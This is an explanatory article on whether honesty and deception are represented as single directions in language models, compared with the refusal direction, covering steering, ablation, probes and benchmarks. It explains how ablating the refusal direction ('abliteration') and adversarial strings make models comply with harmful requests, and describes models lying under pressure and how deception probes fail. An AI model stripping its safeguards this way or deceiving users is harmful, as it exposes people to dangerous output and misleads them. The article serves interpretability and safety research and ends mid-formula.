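# Honesty and Deception Directions in Language Models Compared with the Refusal Direction

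## What are refusal, truth, honesty and deception directions?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers often look in these lists for directions, which are fixed patterns of numbers that each represent one concept or kind of behavior. With a direction, they can measure how strongly the concept is present, strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, and see how the text changes.

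The best-known of these directions is the refusal direction. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 openly available chat models and found a direction in each that controls refusal. Removing it made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers have used the same few tools to look for directions that represent truth and honesty, and to build deception detectors.

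Arditi and colleagues read the refusal result as a sign that current safety fine-tuning is brittle. Some readers might go further and call safety training shallow, meaning that it leaves a model's knowledge and abilities unchanged and only adds one removable mechanism that blocks their use. Developers also train models to be honest, and whether honesty is as easy to remove as refusal depends on how the model represents it. If honest reporting depends on one direction, as refusal seems to, the same worry applies. If it depends on many directions, or on the same components that store the facts, then the refusal result is weak evidence about honesty either way, and we should not expect a single edit to remove or strengthen it.

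### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two parts, attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately, so one layer amounts to two additions:

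x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

An activation is the vector a model computes at one token and one layer. It may contain hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Two facts about the residual stream explain why people look for directions in it. First, information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a concept computed early can affect behavior much later. Second, no single coordinate is special, because the model would behave the same if the whole space were rotated along with the matrices that read from it and write to it. So a concept can correspond to a direction that combines many coordinates, and there is no particular reason to expect it to correspond to just one.

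*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized the claim, now known as the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features of their input as directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders. Processing an input sets thousands of sliders at once, and the activation is the point determined by all their settings together. The activation's projection onto a direction is a single number that measures how far the point lies along that direction.

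*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, because several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Many cases support the weak version, including refusal and truthfulness, and the evidence tends to be clearest in the middle layers. But the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a feature that fails the test is not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. For example, "honesty is a direction" is too vague to test, but researchers can test whether one direction at a particular layer of a particular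 model separates honest from dishonest answers to a particular set of questions.

### Finding a direction, and acting on it

The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Take two sets of prompts that differ in the concept of interest, run the model on both, record the activations at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

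Dividing r by its length, which is the distance between the two averages, gives the unit vector r̂, the direction itself. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed a candidate r at every layer and at each token position after the instruction, and kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts.

Given r, a researcher can intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation:

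x' = x + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. With α = 1, which is what Arditi and colleagues used, the push is as long as the gap between the two averages. Directional ablation instead removes whatever the activation already has along the direction:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Here r̂·x is the projection, computed by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Ablation makes the projection zero and leaves everything at right angles to r̂ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues steered at a single layer but ablated at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could add the direction back.

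As a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so their difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projections onto r̂ are 7.2 and 6.8 for the harmful activations and 2.2 and 1.8 for the harmless ones.

Suppose a fifth, harmless prompt has activation (4, 2). Its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, between those of the two groups. Steering with α = 1 gives (4, 2) + (3, 4) = (7, 6), whose projection is 9, larger than that of either harmful example. Ablating gives (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), whose projection is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0.

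Steering shifts every activation by the same amount along r̂, so the harmful and harmless groups stay 5 apart on average. Ablation sets every activation's component along r̂ to zero, so later layers can no longer use that component to tell the groups apart. The harmless average in the example is 2, not zero, so an ablated activation may not resemble that of an ordinary harmless prompt.

### What a linear probe learns

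A linear probe is a classifier that computes a score w·x + b from an activation x. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that the score is high for one label and low for the other. Because w is a vector, training a probe is another way to find a direction.

In the example above, the probe with w = r̂ and b = −4.5 classifies all four examples correctly. The offset puts the boundary halfway between the group averages of 2 and 7. The fifth activation scores −0.5, so the probe labels it harmless. Another probe, which ignores the second coordinate and labels an activation harmful if its first coordinate is above 3.5, also classifies all four examples correctly, but it labels the fifth harmful. The four examples give no basis for choosing between these probes.

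Such accidents are easy to get when there are thousands of coordinates and fewer examples than coordinates. In discussing why probes trained on one kind of lie so often fail on another, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that many directions fit the training set, and that training can produce a probe that uses any feature that happens to work there. A probe therefore learns a direction that predicts the labels on its training data, but that direction may not represent the concept the labels name.

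The choice of labels can also cause researchers to miss a representation that exists. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a small GPT trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation of the board. When researchers changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. A search for an honesty direction could in principle fail for the same reason.

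Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation of a representation and its use. An accurate probe shows that someone can read information from the model's activations, but not that the model relies on that information to produce its output. Showing that requires intervening, for example by steering or ablation, and seeing the behavior change.

### Mistaken, lying and misleading

People blur the meanings of "truth", "honesty" and "deception" in ordinary speech, and researchers fairly often do so in this literature. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chat model whether a van has ever been in a crash, and the van has been in one.

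Suppose a buyer asks a model selling a van whether the van has ever been in a crash, and it has. If the service history in the model's prompt leaves the crash out and the model answers no, the answer is false, but the model is only mistaken. If the history records the crash and the model still answers no because its instructions push it to close the sale, it is lying. With the same history, the model could instead reply that the van passed a full inspection last month without a single fault. That reply is true, and the model has every reason to believe it, but the buyer is left thinking the van has never been in a crash.

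A model is truthful when what it says matches the facts, and honest when what it says matches what it believes. Deception means deliberately leading someone into a false belief, which is possible without saying anything false.

| Answer to the buyer | Fits the facts | Fits the model's belief | Aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No", from a faulty record | no | yes | no |
| "No", despite the record | no | no | yes |
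| "It passed its inspection" | yes | yes | yes |

A model can also lie by saying something true. Suppose the van never crashed but the record wrongly lists a crash. If the model believes the record and tells the buyer there was no crash, it is lying even though its answer is true. These definitions also count the inspection answer as honest, which most buyers would dispute. The narrow sense of honesty is useful because researchers can check it, provided they can say what the model believes.

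Researchers generally establish what a model believes by asking it when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, then compare it with what the model says under pressure. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, selected multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers correctly when the prompt is neutral and incorrectly when the prompt implies that the user means harm. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the wrong answers, since the model got the neutral versions right. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a stricter criterion in one of its tests, keeping a question only if the model picks the same answer in all ten runs.

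Researchers disagree about the rest of the definition. Ren and colleagues require that the speaker intend the listener to believe the lie, while Wang and colleagues require only that the model believe the statement false. This difference is smaller in practice because Ren and colleagues build the intent into their scenarios and do not test for it in each response. Role-play causes more disagreement. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) measure lies against the beliefs of the default assistant, so a model told to play a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. They chose this standard on safety grounds, because a user may come to believe the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for stating it. Ren and colleagues exclude obvious role-play from their benchmark. Two research groups can therefore label the same transcript differently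 before either trains a probe.

### Different targets

A refusal direction is named for its effect on a model's behavior, since removing it stops refusals and adding it causes them. It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues found it by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, and they concede that it might stand for "harm" or "danger". Truth, honesty and deception directions are mostly named after the labels on the examples that researchers used to find them, and their effect on behavior remains to be shown.

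A truth direction separates statements the model treats as true from statements it treats as false. Researchers typically find one using simple factual sentences, such as statements about where cities are. It tracks the model's belief about a sentence, so it does not measure truthfulness and should mark the mistaken "no" about the van as true. It should mark the lying "no" as false, which is why people use truth directions as lie detectors. But it should also mark a false claim as false when a user types it and the model only reads it, even though the model has not lied.

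An honesty direction is supposed to separate runs in which the model reports what it believes from runs in which it does not. Von Klinski and colleagues describe an influential method from Andy Zou and coauthors, which places the same true scientific statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful, then looks for the direction along which the activations differ. Because the statement is true both times, the difference can come from the instruction but not from the statement's truth value. This is also the method's weakness, since the direction may represent having been told to deceive, whether or not the model does so. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to tell honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank actual lies in the model's own responses. The probes could tell the instructions apart even when the text of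 the response made no relevant claim.

A deception probe should have the widest target, since it should catch the inspection answer as well as the lie, but many have a narrower one. Von Klinski and colleagues note that some probes presented as deception probes are effectively lie detectors, judging by their training data. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, divides deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation. Its falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it ranked a random deceptive case above a random neutral one about 98% of the time (0.5 would be guessing). The detector for all three kinds together reached 0.943. The gap was larger in the share of deceptive cases caught. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the falsification probe caught 56.8% and the combined detector 35.9%. Falsification also made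 up most of the deceptive examples, so even the lower figure is little evidence of how well the detector catches concealment by itself. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini agents, so the probes were not detecting the private beliefs of the agents that did the deceiving.

Deception probes can also flag truthful answers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a model told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When asked whether Boeing had known of software problems before two of its aircraft crashed, the model answered truthfully, but a baseline probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The same probe also flagged harmless fiction. One explanation the paper considers is that the probe responds to departures from what the role calls for, so it would flag a model that tells the truth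 when its role is to lie.

The wording of an answer sometimes doesn't show whether it is a lie. Al Zami and colleagues used a set of hazardous questions to which Llama 3.3 70B often says it doesn't know the answer. In 190 cases, its entire reply was "I do not know the answer." Earlier testing had shown that the model did know the answer in 78 of these cases, so those replies were lies, while the other 112 were honest. A detector that uses only the reply can do no better than chance on these cases. One that uses activations might detect whether the model knows the answer, but the lies and the honest replies were given to different questions, so a probe could still be separating them by topic.

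## What counts as clean control of a behavior?

Removing the refusal direction stops most refusals, and adding it causes them. We would want both results from any direction that controls a behavior cleanly, but a direction could pass both tests and still control the behavior badly. It might garble the text, change several other behaviors, or work on average while backfiring on many individual prompts. These are the criteria for comparing refusal, truth and honesty directions:

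| Criterion | Measure |
|---|---|
| Necessity | How much of the behavior disappears after directional ablation |
| Sufficiency | How often adding the direction produces the behavior where it would not normally occur |
| Steady dose response | Whether the behavior increases with each increase in steering strength, and how steeply |
| Few reversals | The share of inputs that move the wrong way |
| Transfer | The effect on new kinds of prompts, compared with that of a direction found on those prompts |
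| Few side effects | The change in scores on tests of other behaviors |
| Intact fluency | The change in the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text |
| Advantage over baselines | The gain over a random direction of the same length, and over a plain instruction in the prompt |

A direction can be sufficient to produce a behavior without being necessary for it, because a model may have more than one way to produce that behavior. If either of two mechanisms can trigger a refusal, adding the direction for one will cause refusals, but ablating that direction will leave the other mechanism working.

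The baselines matter because steering a model strongly enough in any direction disrupts it, and the model then gets more questions wrong, which can look like dishonesty. Steering should also be compared with prompting. If asking a model to be honest works as well as steering it, the direction may still show how the model represents honesty, but it adds little control.

### Steering that works only on average

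Early steering papers mostly reported averages across inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) looked at individual inputs, testing Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most of the datasets were about a model's opinions, personality or attitudes to AI, but they also included TruthfulQA and a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

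Tan and colleagues found each direction by contrastive activation addition (CAA), a form of difference-in-means. For every question, CAA records the activation at the answer token twice, once with the answer that shows the behavior and once with the answer that does not. The average difference is the steering vector. To score an input, they took the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for the answer that shows the behavior and subtracted its logit for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the scores, and used its slope as their measure of steerability. If the score rises from −1 at α = −1 to 3 at α = 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that input.

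Every behavior had some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the inputs did. An average can hide this. If half the inputs move 3 points in the right direction and the other half move 1 point in the wrong direction, the average still improves by 1 point.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomized whether A or B marked the target answer in the training data, but models were still easier to steer toward the target when it had one letter rather than the other. Which letter made steering easier differed between datasets. "Yes" and "no" had similar effects. Balancing the examples therefore does not guarantee that a vector affects only the intended behavior, and a steering result on a multiple-choice honesty test could partly reflect the format.

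Steering vectors transferred to new prompts better than these results might suggest. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, then applied vectors found under other instructions. Steering tended to work well under the new prompts on the same datasets where it had worked well under the original ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behavior more. This would be a drawback for an honesty direction, which people would most want to use when a prompt pushes the model to lie.

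The same datasets also tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues raise three possible explanations. Some behaviors may be harder to steer in general, some datasets may be poor examples of the behavior they are named for, or one label may cover several behaviors that a model represents separately. I think the third is especially plausible for honesty, given how many things the word covers.

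### What predicts unreliable steering

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the activations. They applied CAA to 36 of these datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two geometric measures predicted which datasets would steer well. The first is how closely the example pairs agree with the steering vector. Each pair gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Cosine similarity measures how closely each difference lines up with that average (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction). If three pairs give differences of (4, 0), (4, 0) and (−2, 0), their average is (2, 0), which points the same way as the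 first two but the opposite way from the third. Adding the average could well push an input like the third toward the wrong answer. In the real datasets, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

The second measure is d′, the distance between the two groups' averages along the steering direction divided by their spread. The groups formed tight, separate clusters in easily steered datasets but overlapped in the others, where the direction captured the average difference between the groups but was a poor guide to any one example. Both measures require only the activations of the example pairs, so researchers could check an honesty dataset before steering anything.

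Changing the prompts that produced the vectors did not fix the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. The vectors from all seven had a positive average effect and none was clearly best, yet vectors for the same behavior from different formats had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Small samples don't explain the disagreement, because with 200 to 500 examples, redrawing the examples for a given format produced almost the same vector, with a similarity above 0.99. So a vector can be stable and still be only one of several that steer the behavior about equally well, which is a reason to be careful about calling any of them "the" direction.

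*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes the failures to using a constant shift, which is too simple to approximate representations that are often not linear. The geometric results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a dataset that mixes several behaviors, each with a good direction of its own. Neither Tan's group nor Braun's steered refusal, so their results do not show whether steering would have been more reliable for refusal under the same conditions.

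### The same methods on different behaviors

Comparing refusal with honesty across separate papers is risky because the papers often use different methods. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared several methods at the same layer, using a dataset about willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. CAA reached 74% accuracy in producing the target answer, while two methods based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most, reached 48%. If one group finds a refusal direction with difference-in-means and another finds an honesty direction with PCA, a difference in how well the two directions control behavior could come from the method alone.

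*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), called SteeringControl in an earlier version, is the closest thing to a side-by-side test. It tests five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The three main targets are suppressing refusal, reducing hallucination and reducing social bias. The benchmark also measures how steering toward each target affects the untargeted behaviors, using 18 datasets in all.

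None of the targets is honesty. The nearest is extrinsic hallucination, measured with factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. These questions test truthfulness, and a model can fail them by not knowing the answer. The other hallucination target, intrinsic hallucination, concerns whether the model stays faithful to a passage in the prompt. Some of those passages contradict what the model learned in training, so it can score well by repeating a claim it would otherwise reject. TruthfulQA, sycophancy and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a statement the user asked the model to reword) appear only as side effects.

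Siu and colleagues define effectiveness as the share of the remaining gap that steering closes:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The score is the share of the gap to 1.0 that is closed, averaged over the target's datasets. For example, a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 counts as 0.25. For refusal, the score is instead the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with.

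Refusal was the easiest target by this measure. Two methods that ablate a difference-in-means direction closed more than half the gap on Llama and Qwen. One sets the projection to zero, as Arditi and colleagues did, and the other sets it to the average for harmless prompts. Bias steering never closed 20% of the gap, perhaps because the models already scored well. Extrinsic hallucination barely improved in Gemma or Qwen. In Llama, CAA and PCA raised accuracy by about half, but from a low base. In the default setting, no method got any of the three models above 14.5% on the validation questions. Steering may be unable to supply a fact the model never learned, so this failure is weak evidence about whether honesty can be steered.

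Some methods also failed to control refusal. In the default setting, the three methods that add a direction never got a model to comply with more than 7% of harmful validation prompts, while zero-ablation reached 78% on Qwen and 80% on Llama. One of the three was CAA, which also uses difference-in-means but found its direction from multiple-choice questions about whether an instruction was harmful. Someone who had tried only those three might have concluded that refusal has no controlling direction, so a failed attempt to steer honesty does not by itself show that honesty lacks one.

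By default, Siu and colleagues also apply a check related to fluency, discarding any intervention that changes next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 in KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities match. No zero-ablation direction for refusal passed this check on Gemma. Removing the check made refusal and hallucination steering more effective but often more than doubled the side effects. Applying the intervention only to prompts that resembled the target kept refusal suppression about as strong, with side effects close to those of the default setting.

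To measure side effects, which they call entanglement, Siu and colleagues square the change on each untargeted dataset, average the squares and take the square root. Changes of 3 and 4 points combine to about 3.5. The table gives their results in percentage points, pooled across the three models:

| Behavior tested | Steering refusal | Steering hallucination | Steering bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
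| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| TruthfulQA and sneaking | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | not applicable | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | not applicable |
| Refusal | not applicable | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Refusal steering looks clean on reasoning scores, which hardly moved, but not on social behaviors, which changed a great deal. The reasoning result agrees with the small benchmark changes in the original refusal paper. The figures probably understate the side effects of effective refusal steering, because they pool all five methods and three of those barely suppressed refusal.

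The scores most closely related to honesty moved in different directions. Almost all of the change in social behaviors was for the worse, and suppressing refusal made models significantly more sycophantic. On TruthfulQA and sneaking combined, improvements outweighed harms, which happened in none of the table's other 17 combinations. Averaging these results into one "honesty" score would hide the difference.

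Siu and colleagues suggest that difference-in-means works well for refusal because the boundary between refusing and complying is sharp, while hallucination is not a single concept. They say this is a hypothesis that their data cannot distinguish from other explanations. They also compare steering only with the unsteered model, so it is unclear how well a random direction or a simple prompt would have done. All the models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although the pattern of side effects was similar in two smaller Qwen models.

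### Scoring a refusal and scoring a lie

Some of the apparent difference between refusal and honesty may come from measurement. A reader, or another model acting as judge, can usually tell from the text alone whether an answer declines a request. On 100 sampled outputs, Siu and colleagues found that their automated judge of harmful compliance agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

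Agreement was lower for the tests that include sycophancy and sneaking, averaging 0.71 in earlier work that Siu and colleagues cite. Their sycophancy judge, GPT-4o, checks whether a response shows "even slight dishonesty" to reinforce the user's views. It is given only the prompt and the response, so it has no separate evidence of what the tested model believes. Siu and colleagues advise treating these scores as rough trends.

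Identifying a lie requires evidence of what the model believes, which researchers usually get by asking it the same question under neutral conditions. Steering complicates this because it may change what the model believes as well as what it reports. Suppose a model reads a van's service history and correctly says the van has crashed, but when steered says it has not. The steered model might be lying, or the steering might have damaged its ability to read the service history. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask the question again under neutral conditions with the steering still on. If the model then answers correctly, a lie is the better explanation. If it answers incorrectly, the steering may have changed its belief or made it lie in both settings, and researchers can't tell which from the answers alone. Refusal experiments avoid this problem because researchers can identify a refusal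 without knowing what the model believes.

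## How cleanly does one direction control refusal?

### The original experiments

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, none of which they had used to find the refusal direction. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests, but ablating the direction lowered their refusal rates and led them to give unsafe answers.

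Adding the direction instead made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions that they normally answered. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to check whether the answers were harmful. Phrase matching alone is unreliable because, as Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC*, "I" can begin either a refusal or a compliant answer. Their method doesn't use the model's output text. It picks the direction that, when ablated, makes activations on harmful prompts most similar to those on harmless ones. On Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the directions it picked controlled refusal about as well as those from earlier methods, so the original result probably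 doesn't depend on the list of phrases.

The way Arditi and colleagues chose each direction makes the result look somewhat cleaner. They discarded candidates that failed to cause refusals when added or that changed the model's behavior much on harmless prompts when ablated, then picked the one that suppressed refusal best. The chosen direction was therefore guaranteed to meet several of the criteria for clean control on the validation prompts. It also worked on new prompts, so the result was not just a selection effect, but most candidates could have failed. They describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to find the direction.

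To measure side effects, they edited each model's weights so that it could no longer write to the direction. This edit, now widely known as abliteration, has the same effect as ablating the direction throughout the run. They tested the edited models on MMLU (questions on academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (math word problems). The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family:

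| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

On the three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original models' scores for every model tested except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. TruthfulQA scores dropped consistently. The knowledge and reasoning benchmarks would not show a change like the rise in sycophancy that *SteeringSafety* found when it suppressed refusal.

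The refusal direction does well on three criteria for clean control, namely necessity, sufficiency and transfer to new requests of the same kind. On fluency, the models' predictions of ordinary text suggest that ablating the direction suppresses refusal more precisely than subtracting it from the activations does. The main experiments provide little evidence about dose response because they add the direction at only one strength. They were also unlikely to reveal reversals, where an intervention has the opposite of its intended effect, because the models already refused almost every harmful request and answered almost every harmless one.

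### System prompts and the meaning of the direction

The control was less clean on HarmBench, another benchmark, where Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on 159 harmful requests. HarmBench's rules keep each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The table gives the percentage of requests with which each model complied, according to HarmBench's own classifier:

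| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the content of the prompts does not fully explain the gap. The two families may also differ in how they respond to system prompts in general. Under its default prompt, an edited Llama-2 70B still complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, so the direction was not necessary for refusal in that setting.

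The edit bypassed refusal more often than human-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded on 28% to 42% of requests with the unedited Qwen models and on less than 1% with the unedited Llama-2 models.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. In the yoga answer, the model gave danger as its reason for refusing, which fits the idea that the direction represents harm or danger. But refusals often cite danger, so a model made to refuse a harmless request might give that reason even if the direction represented only refusal. Later work that separates harmfulness from refusal inside the model is also relevant.

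There is better evidence that the direction plays a part in refusal when nobody edits the activations. Adding certain strings of text to a harmful request makes a model comply with it. Arditi and colleagues examined one such string on Qwen 1.8B. It lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left the similarity high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the added string. This was one string on one small model, but it links the direction to a change in refusal caused by input text alone.

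### Cones of refusal directions

Difference-in-means yields one direction for each layer and token position, so it could easily miss others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step so that ablating it would remove refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ablating these directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

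They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone of dimension N consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to one another. For a region to count as a refusal cone, every direction in it has to control refusal, both when added and when ablated. A cone of dimension one is just a single direction.

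Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's projections onto b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 5. A harmful request with projections (4, 3) has a sum of 7, so the model refuses. Ablating b₁ leaves (0, 3) and ablating b₂ leaves (4, 0), and the model complies either way. It also complies after ablating the mixture 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂, which leaves (1.12, −0.84). The coefficients can't be negative, though. Ablating 0.8b₁ − 0.6b₂ leaves (2.88, 3.84), which adds up to 6.72, so the model still refuses.

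In the example, infinitely many directions work, but the model's decision depends on one number, the sum. So a cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them. The least effective directions got worse as the number of dimensions grew, and did so faster in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions leveled off at four.

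To find out whether different directions act on different mechanisms, they first had to deal with a misleading shortcut. It is tempting to treat directions at right angles as independent, because ablating one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged. If r·v = 0, then

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x

But this holds only at the point of ablation. Later layers compute new values from the altered activation, and those values can change the projection onto r. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means one, later layers expressed the difference-in-means direction less strongly. Ablating the difference-in-means direction also made later layers express the other direction less strongly.

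They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. With this requirement added, the search still found several refusal directions that worked better than random vectors, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no such gain, so the independent directions probably capture different parts of refusal.

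The results fit better with several signals that add up than with signals that act as backups for one another, because ablating just one removes some refusals. As in the example, removing any large contribution can bring the total below the threshold.

Optimization may find directions that work when someone intervenes on them but that the model never normally uses. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained strings of text to suppress one of the independent directions. The strings suppressed it, which shows that input text can affect that direction, and the model complied with 36% of the harmful requests. But they also trained the strings to make the model comply, so the 36% can't be attributed to that direction alone. They also acknowledge as a limitation that they optimized all their directions toward the same target answers. They generated those answers by intervening on the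 difference-in-means direction, so the search may have favored directions with similar effects.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. For example, they may lack a needed file, be unable to draw a picture, or be asked about a childhood they didn't have. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of requests. Some categories involve safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, are impossible to answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat it as a person. One consists of harmless requests that look dangerous.

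In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions for hate speech and crime were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that look dangerous were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.06. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type, but sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions from fresh samples of the same category had an average similarity above 0.95. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests the model could not carry out or understand.

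Steering with any of these directions had much the same effect. At high strength, the models refused nearly everything, harmful or not, which would make any set of directions look alike, so the intermediate strengths are more informative. Steering Gemma at strength 60 along the direction for requests that treat it as a person made it refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. Steering along the crime direction at half that strength gave rates of 98% and 66%. The strength required therefore varied by direction, but the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was roughly the same.

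The directions did change how the model refused. Under the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every Gemma refusal cited its limits as an AI, while the hate speech direction mostly produced refusals about harm. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where refusals under the direction for treating the model as a person were most often about safety.

One way to reconcile 11 directions with a single lever is to suppose that they share a component. Take two refusal directions,

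d₁ = 0.6c + 0.8s₁ and d₂ = 0.6c + 0.8s₂

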